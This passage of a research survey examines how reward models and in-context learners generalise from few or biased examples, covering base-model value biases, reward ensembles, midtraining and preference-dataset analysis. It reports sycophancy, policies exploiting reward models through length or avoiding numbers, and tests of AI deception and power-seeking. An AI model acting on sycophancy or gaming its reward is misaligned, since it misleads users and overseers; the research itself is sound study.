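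When two features explain the examples equally well, there is no right answer, and the model's choice reveals its inductive bias. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples of this kind, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models showed a strong bias towards sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. On questions about a passage and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. On toxic comments, neither model showed a clear bias.

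Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards one feature, and the table shows how often the models' labels then matched it. The "default" feature is the one the original dataset labels, and "alternative" features include length, punctuation and topic. The default columns leave out the sentiment data, where the models needed no steering.

| Added to the prompt | Default, davinci | Default, text-davinci-002 | Alternative, davinci | Alternative, text-davinci-002 |
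|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A reason after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Examples that separate the features | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, only one rule fits all the examples, so a learner that eliminated every rule that failed to fit would score 100%. Text-davinci-002 reached only 51.6% on the alternative features. A Bayesian learner that expected one label in ten to be wrong would shift its odds by a factor of 9 with each exception, or 6,561 after four. Its prior would have to be extremely strong to outweigh that evidence. Results varied widely between features, and Si and colleagues report that text-davinci-002 kept using sentiment even when both instructions and exceptions pointed to punctuation.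 Writing out a reason worked better than adding exceptions in this case, which is relevant to whether annotators should give reasons as well as choices.

Examples can also omit a kind of case. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums such as j + o − 6. Each example was a dialogue in which the user was asked for the values of both unknowns and then given the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2 it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer 8. All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, which should have ruled out the second rule. Only an example with no unknowns could have contradicted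 that rule, because any example with unknowns fits both.

These models are several generations old, and their particular biases are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models still depend on which examples the prompt contains, however. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on two tasks, one where the answer was the name of a sport and one where it was the name of a person. For each task, the researchers made a pool of ambiguous examples that several rules could explain and a pool of identifying examples that pointed to one rule. They drew two, four or eight examples from one pool and kept the prompt format and test questions the same. Identifying examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. Bayes' rule predicts this, because another ambiguous example doesn't change the relative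 odds of the remaining rules.

Even with informative examples, in-context learning shows biases that no sensible prior would produce. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) cites earlier findings that the choice and order of examples can move performance from nearly random to the level of a fine-tuned model. Models also tend to favour whichever label is most common or most recent in the prompt. Si and colleagues had to shuffle their examples and correct for these tendencies before taking their own measurements.

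### Learning preferences from tens of pairs

Under ideal conditions, twenty preference pairs could be enough for a reward model to identify the intended feature among 16,000. Suppose exactly one feature is intended, the labels contain no errors, and the two responses in each pair differ at random in every feature. An irrelevant feature then predicts the winner half the time. After ten pairs, about 16 irrelevant features will have predicted every winner by chance. After twenty pairs, the expected number is 0.015, so the intended feature will almost certainly be the only one that predicted every winner.

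Real pairs are less helpful, since a feature that goes with the intended one in 90% of pairs has a 35% chance of remaining a candidate after ten pairs and a 12% chance after twenty. Noise increases the number of labels needed even more. If annotators pick the better response 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a lead of 1, each label carries at most 0.16 bits. Identifying one feature among 16,000 takes about 14 bits, or at least 87 labels. With only 20 plausible candidates, the minimum falls to 27 labels.

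Methods for small datasets therefore depend on narrowing the candidate criteria before using the labels. One way is to have a language model propose criteria in plain words, such as "prefers answers that admit uncertainty", and then weight each by how well it predicts the labeled choices. The language model in effect supplies the prior, and people can read the resulting list and remove any criterion they didn't intend. But if every preferred answer is both detailed and long, the choices will support "prefers detail" and "prefers length" equally, and how the two are ranked will reflect the language model's bias.

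Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, reduce the candidates differently. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. They count how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, then keep the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small network learns to score answers using only the values of those 256 features. The method still needs about 1,000 labelled examples.

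With the same 1,000 examples and less than 1% as many trained parameters, this method beat all the other reward models Liu and colleagues tried on a test of truthfulness and most of them on two tests of safety. The other models included a standard reward model and several language models trained to act as judges. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets, so the results don't show whether the method relied on intended features or correlated ones. Its selection rule makes reliance on correlated features more likely, because it keeps features that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. In Moya and colleagues' theorem, the same average difference gives spurious features their weight.

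Personalisation is also difficult because one user may provide only a few labels. If developers already have separate scores for a few qualities, such as brevity and warmth, the model needs to learn only a weight for each, which represents how much this user cares about it. But with 20 labels on pairs that differ by 1 in a quality, the standard error on its weight is still about 0.45 when choices are close to even. Those labels are enough to distinguish a user who clearly likes brevity from one who clearly dislikes it, but too few to rank two moderate preferences. The error is larger if the warm replies this user saw were also the short ones.

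Developers can turn demonstrations into preference pairs without further labelling by marking each demonstration as better than something the model wrote for the same prompt. Five demonstrations can yield hundreds of pairs, but these are not hundreds of independent samples because they reuse the same five demonstrations. The two texts in each pair also differ in everything that separates the person's writing from the model's, including length, spelling and favourite phrases. A judge who asks only whether an output resembles the person's writing would reward all of these traits. A test of which traits the person meant would need outputs that keep the intended quality but drop the person's other habits.

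A developer with a few examples can also put them in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, using new datasets built to require different kinds of generalisation. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from information in context, though fine-tuning did well in some cases where earlier work had found failures. The datasets tested what models could infer from the information, not what people prefer. More flexible generalisation from preference examples could help or harm, since a model that infers more from five examples may also generalise from their incidental features.

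## Reward models trained on the same data from different starting models

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text. To measure how the starting model affects the reward model, researchers train different starting models on the same preference data. If the data alone determined the result, the reward models would all rank answers the same way.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can favor different answers if they start from different models. One developer trained two reward models on the same data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues,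 2026) examines how general this difference is and where it comes from.

### Words about agency and words about communion

Psychologists have compiled dictionaries of words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, each score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. For some analyses, they scored every token in the vocabulary.

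For the "best thing" prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a good deal. Among the ten top-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore favored agency only relative to Gemma-based ones, since communion words outnumbered agency words at the top of both lists.

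The "worst thing" prompts test whether a model gives some words high scores whatever the question. The pattern reversed for words about agency and communion, as it should if the scores reflect values. The results were less clear for a second dictionary, of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both kinds of prompt, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. Those differences may have more to do with vocabulary than with values.

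Another weakness of comparing released models is that they differ in size, training data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves, then trained their own reward models.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can rank the same words by how likely the model is to give them as answers. Christian and colleagues did this for 82 nouns with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "worst thing" prompts. The difference appeared both in the chat versions, which had been trained on human feedback, and in the versions with pretraining only, so training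 on human feedback is not needed to produce it.

By the identity behind DPO, any two language models also define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the reward is proportional to log q − log p, up to a constant. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

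score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a much larger log ratio, 13.8, but a score of only 0.000007. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered them.

Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the original question, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. These pairings are not independent evidence because they all compare the same two families. With only two families, a difference in word probabilities would match the direction of the difference in reward scores half the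 time by chance. The controlled training runs are stronger evidence that the starting model matters, though they don't show how the preference gets from word probabilities into reward scores.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. They used one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

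With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over about the first 4,000 training steps. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families", and the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", so the preference data contained some evidence about these values. But the gap then stabilised and remained after 9,578 steps.

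More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and across the runs, about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. Each run made two passes through its data, so the largest run also had about eight times as many training steps as the smallest. The plateau with 77,000 pairs suggests that extra steps alone would not have been enough.

The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to other starting models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training, and it still differed from both other models after training on the largest dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between publicly released Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The models' developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's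 ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

These numbers also depend on which responses people compared. The two responses in an ordinary chat pair probably differ very little in whether they favour love or freedom, so each label gives little information about that preference. Pairs that directly contrast love with freedom might close the gap with far fewer labels, but these experiments did not include any.

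Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, but people rarely ask chatbots to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The training pairs contain longer responses, so a single word is an unusual input for a reward model, and the starting model should matter most for unusual inputs. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of two to nine tokens, which found similar patterns. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested full-length responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. It reports that reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. This shows that the starting model affects scores for ordinary responses, but not that it changes which values a reward model favors.

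The trained reward models were also small, at 2 to 3 billion parameters. The growing gap in word probabilities gives some reason to expect the effect in larger models, but we don't know how much preference data larger models would need.

### Starting models that differ only by chance

Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, design and later training. An earlier experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided nearly all of these differences. The researchers pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each one read from the same collection. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

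The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table shows the average score of the chosen summary for the largest models.

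| Scored by | One summary, no choice | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Reward models from the same pretrained version | 0.67 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Reward models from other pretrained versions | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

Some drop between the first row and the others is inevitable, because choosing the highest-scoring response favors responses that the scoring model overrates. The difference between the last two rows is more informative, since neither group of reward models chose the responses. Reward models from the same pretrained version as the one that chose the responses shared more of its errors. Given 16 summaries, two reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained version and 40% if they didn't.

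The reward models disagreed more after a policy was trained on one of them, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was small. The same shift misled the simulated robots, but here the test accuracies did not indicate which reward model would go wrong, or where. Reward models trained from the same starting model still disagreed somewhat, so randomness in fine-tuning also determined some of what the preference data left open.

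### What averaging reward models can fix

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. But scores from separate models aren't directly comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a training pair. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the sum of those two scores towards zero.

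Each ensemble combined five reward models, which started either from the same pretrained version of a language model or from five different ones. When the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the original policy's output 85.3% of the time. Ensembles raised this to 87.3% with a shared pretrained version and 90.0% with different ones. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model used as a judge also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings of chat responses showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

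Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove an error that all the models share. Suppose each score equals the true reward plus a shared error b and an independent error. Averaging five models reduces the typical size of the independent error to 45% of its original value but leaves b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the ensemble's average reward, including any shared bias.

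Eisenstein and colleagues found several such biases. Policies trained on the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

The share of chat responses written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so counting them would not have revealed a preference. Lists might occur with some other feature that annotators liked, or the bias might come from what the five pretrained versions had in common, including their design and the text they were trained on.

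An ensemble of Llama-, Gemma- and Qwen-based reward models would probably have more varied errors. But averaging a model that favours "Freedom" with one that favours "Love" gives a compromise between the preferences of two starting models, which may be far from what the annotators would have chosen.

### Documents read before fine-tuning

Researchers can also change the starting model on purpose. They continue a language model's pretraining on documents about some rule or value, a step called midtraining, and then fine-tune it on examples. Because the models differ only in those documents, the cause of any difference in their behavior is clearer than in a comparison of Llama with Gemma. However, most of these experiments fine-tune a policy on demonstrations, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

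*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules picked the same crew. In later cases where the rules picked different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

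The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a weakness of midtraining, but it is roughly what a good learner should do, because the other 8,028 examples fit both rules equally well. Whether it is desirable depends on whether the 164 examples are corrections or mistakes. Questioning the first model wouldn't have exposed the change, because in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

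Documents were less effective at teaching rules that the examples never showed. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with documents about them and 19% without. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a third model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after training on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task.

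Documents might also change behaviour directly, without affecting how the model generalises from examples. Baines and colleagues separated these effects while repeating an earlier experiment on six open models. Its documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and its fine-tuning examples expressed that liking. If T is how strongly a model favours affordability, say, the effect of the documents on generalisation is

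[T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples)] − [T(documents, no examples) − T(no documents, no examples)]

A positive result means the documents had a larger effect when the examples followed them. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability, while the Mistral Nemo model showed it for affordability but not for America.

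In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on examples that combined dangerous advice with a harmless feature, a distinctive style such as German or Shakespearean prose. They first trained one version on documents explaining that AIs give harmful answers only in a quarantine mode, which a new token marks. They then fine-tuned the model in that mode and tested it outside the mode. The documents reduced dangerous advice from 49% to 21% of answers, while the writing style still carried over. The results did not hold up reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, then dropping that instruction for the test, reduced dangerous advice more than the documents did.

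Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did include preference pairs in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text about AI, then gave them all the same fine-tuning, including DPO on 270,000 pairs. Given a choice between two actions, the model trained on extra stories about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data were mostly about misuse, while the test was about deception and power-seeking, so the preferences had little bearing on the test questions. The direction of the effect was not always predictable, because a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs also ended up choosing harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

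OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a more limited effect in a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained versions of the model on the documents from Tice and colleagues, then on mathematical reasoning and coding, without safety training. The documents still affected answers to questions like those in the stories. But in more realistic chats and agent tasks, models trained on documents about good AIs behaved about as well as those trained on documents about bad AIs.

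Anthropic's researchers have the impression that training Claude on demonstrations together with the principles behind good behaviour works better than training it on demonstrations alone. The shipping experiment is consistent with this, since documents helped most when the examples also showed the rule in use.

### Concepts and preferences that come with the starting model

A reward model can learn an intended concept from only a few examples when its starting model already represents features such as accuracy or politeness, because fewer labels are needed when fewer features are plausible. The T5 results are consistent with this explanation. Reward models trained on the same summary preferences had an average accuracy of 65.8% with the smallest starting model and 71.4% with the largest, though a larger network may also fit the labels better for other reasons.

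The preference for "Love" or "Freedom" could come from the same process. The layer that produces the score is usually new, so at first it has no meaningful preference for either word. Suppose annotators prefer an encouraging reply to a curt one. If one language model represents encouragement mainly as warmth, training will raise the weight on warmth, which also raises the score for "Love". If another represents it mainly as support for a person's own goals, the same label will raise the score for "Freedom". Both reward models have learned what the annotators showed them, along with a preference the annotators never expressed. Christian and colleagues leave the actual mechanism to future work on the models' internals.

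On this account, developers can't keep the useful concepts and remove the unwanted preferences just by choosing a more neutral starting model, but they can add examples relevant to those preferences. In the shipping experiment, 164 such examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents, while 77,000 general preference pairs left a lasting gap between Llama and Gemma. The experiments differ in model size and training method, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the number of relevant examples matters much more than the size of the dataset.

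Training reward models from several base models can help developers find questions that the preference data doesn't settle. Where the models' scores disagree, the data probably left something open, and developers can ask annotators to compare those responses. Agreement is less informative because the models can share a flaw. For example, three of the five T5 reward models and their ensemble all led to answers full of lists.

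## What preference datasets contain

Developers can search preference data for misleading patterns before they train a reward model on it. The simplest way is to count how often a pattern occurs, such as annotators choosing the longer response. But counting works only for properties someone has already thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds properties in the data without anyone having to name them first.

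### What the pairs can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish what a dataset can measure from what its annotators preferred. A dataset can measure a preference only if some of its pairs contain responses that differ in that respect. For example, if both responses to every question about abortion decline to answer, the labels can't show whether annotators wanted an answer. This is an instance of the earlier result that labels give no information about a direction in which no pair differs.

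The method begins with an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between responses A and B, but nobody can read this difference directly. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, like the one in *SparseRM*, to rebuild each difference from a few learned features:

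e_A − e_B ≈ D z

Here e_A and e_B are the two embeddings, z lists how strongly each feature is present, and D translates the features back into embeddings. Each dataset has 32 features, and on average four are nonzero for a given pair. A positive value means A shows the feature more, and a negative value means B does.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset pass this test. These two steps don't use the labels, so developers can check what a dataset can measure before they pay annotators.

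The last step uses the labels. For each feature j, a logistic regression predicts the annotator's choice:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β z_j + γ ℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count, so β compares responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues report each effect as the predicted chance that A wins when A shows the feature more, minus the chance when B does. An effect of −34 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time.

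The analysis covered seven datasets. LMArena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots, and the Reddit data come from upvotes on comments. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators chose between chatbot responses. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but their preference pairs measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment.

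Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict labels with AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average, they captured 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing and 84% of the advantage available from the full embeddings. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), which applies the same approach to six datasets, also found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

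These results largely leave out accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Their method can detect a preference for lists or a confident tone, but not whether the responses with lists were also more accurate.

### Conflicts between datasets

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate, in points | How often it occurs |
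|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
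| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each of the first five datasets to compare them on the same features. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena and the largest disadvantage in PRISM.

Developers often mix such datasets. A reward model trained on the mixture might average the conflicting preferences, or it might learn to apply each one to the kind of prompt it came from. In the second case, its scores on a new prompt would depend on which dataset the prompt resembles.

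Annotators within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, the average annotator clearly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

Many of the LMArena votes against refusals favoured a response with harmful content over one that correctly refused to produce it. A reward model trained on the LMArena data chose the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

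Only the labels changed between the two runs, so the comparison is direct evidence that a small set of votes caused much of the unsafe scoring. It doesn't show why people voted that way. They might have disliked refusals in general without wanting harmful content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because responses that avoided sexual content still lost more often after Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Reversing the votes also replaces the users' judgement with the developers', which corrects the data only if the developers' judgement is the intended one.

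### Different principles for the same labels

A language model can also read the pairs and write down principles that would explain the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) looks for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the annotators' labels as possible.

The algorithm first shows a language model each pair with its label and asks for rules that might explain the choice. It groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to every pair, either choosing a response or marking the rule as irrelevant. The final list contains the rules, usually five, with the highest number of correct choices minus incorrect ones.

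Generating principles from preference labels works well when the labels follow simple rules. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs whose labels followed three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A model reproduced 87% of the labels with the generated principles and 38% without them.

Human choices gave less distinctive results. Findeis and colleagues generated principles from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements, and tested them on 65 others. Over six runs with different random seeds, the lists of principles matched between 41 and 47 of the 65 test labels, and the differences between runs could easily be due to chance. Three of the six lists included principles that favoured verbose or redundant answers, while one generated list favoured concise answers. The researchers call this the Rashomon effect, in which different explanations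 fit the same data about equally well.

The language model also reproduced slightly more of the labels without the principles (73% on average) than with them (68%). Its default judgments of answers already resembled the annotators', so a list of principles could score well without explaining the annotators' choices.

Findeis and colleagues therefore also tried reversing every label. The model then agreed with only 27% of the labels without principles and 66% with generated ones, so the principles did contain information about the labels. But reversing the model's own choices gave 72% agreement. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may make the model contrary in general, even on pairs the principles don't cover.

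Very small datasets make the problem worse. One LMArena user had cast 12 votes and another had cast 9. Personal principles raised agreement with the first user's votes from 83% to 93%, and with the second's from 89% to 94%. These gains amount to about one vote and half a vote, and the researchers measured them on the same votes that had produced the principles. If a language model proposed 100 irrelevant rules, about two would match at least eight of nine votes by chance.

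Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. In a regression that combined both sets, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each method had found patterns that the other missed. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe responses in LMArena votes, but it tended to find broader principles.

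### Longer responses and how reward models treat them

Length is the easiest feature to count, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted it in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. The Stack data rank technical answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred response with a prompt for a helpful answer and the rejected one with a prompt for an unhelpful answer, and nobody judged the results. The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score eight new responses per prompt.

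| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance but the highest correlation between length and reward score. This is possible because the correlation depends on what else the reward model has learned. A model that had learned nothing but a slight preference for length would have a correlation close to 1. Over several passes through the training data, most of the WebGPT reward model's score differences stayed near zero. Where a difference was large, it usually favoured the longer response, even when annotators had chosen the shorter one.

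Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference for longer responses into a large change in behaviour. With the WebGPT reward model, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training and found that improvement at a given length explained only 2% of the gain in reward for WebGPT, compared with 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit.

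Researchers trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. On the WebGPT dataset, language models acting as judges preferred the responses of the policy trained on length to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges may favour length, so this doesn't show that longer answers were better.

The researchers balanced the data by removing pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each length difference. This eliminates the average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, which the theory calls mean spurious bias. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model also lost nearly all of its accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

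Singhal and colleagues take the RLCD result as a sign that easy features can dominate what a reward model learns, even from balanced data. The reward model may instead have learned to value detail, which also made new responses longer. A correlation between reward and length can't distinguish these explanations.

Results from Findeis and colleagues also suggest that annotators may like the additional content in longer answers but dislike repetition. The researchers had a language model apply possible principles to pairs from LMArena and PRISM. Choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 57% of the labels in LMArena and 58% in PRISM. Choosing the response with redundant information matched only 40% and 35%, although this principle applied to far fewer pairs.

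The direction of the association also depends on the task. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the correlation with length was about −0.3. Refusals are often short, and declining is often the harmless response.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human preferences encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. Each feature had the value 1 if response A showed it more, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did.

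A logistic regression on all the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although a confident tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Annotators tended to choose the more truthful response when the other features were equal.

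The ranking slightly overstates the importance of agreement. GPT-4 labeled agreement with explicit views and agreement with implicit views as separate features, but the two overlapped too much for the regression to estimate their effects reliably. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported the combined effect, which is more likely to exceed the effect of a single feature.

A more serious problem is that agreement in this sense includes ordinary helpfulness. If a user says they are vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe agrees with their stated preferences better than a beef recipe does. Annotators should choose it, and it isn't sycophantic, but the regression treats it the same as a response that endorses a false belief.

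Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare responses to 266 common misconceptions. One response corrected the misconception and explained the error, and the other argued persuasively for it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held these beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes show that people can fail to recognise a persuasive falsehood, not that they prefer responses that agree with them.

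### Why a regression can't find the annotators' reasons

The −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect a preference for responses that stayed on topic. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. They doubt that the annotators disliked environmental advice, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

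Both explanations can produce the same win rate. Suppose annotators don't care about sustainability, but an off-topic response wins only 25% of the time against one that is on topic. If the response about sustainability is off topic in two thirds of the pairs and equally relevant in the rest, it wins

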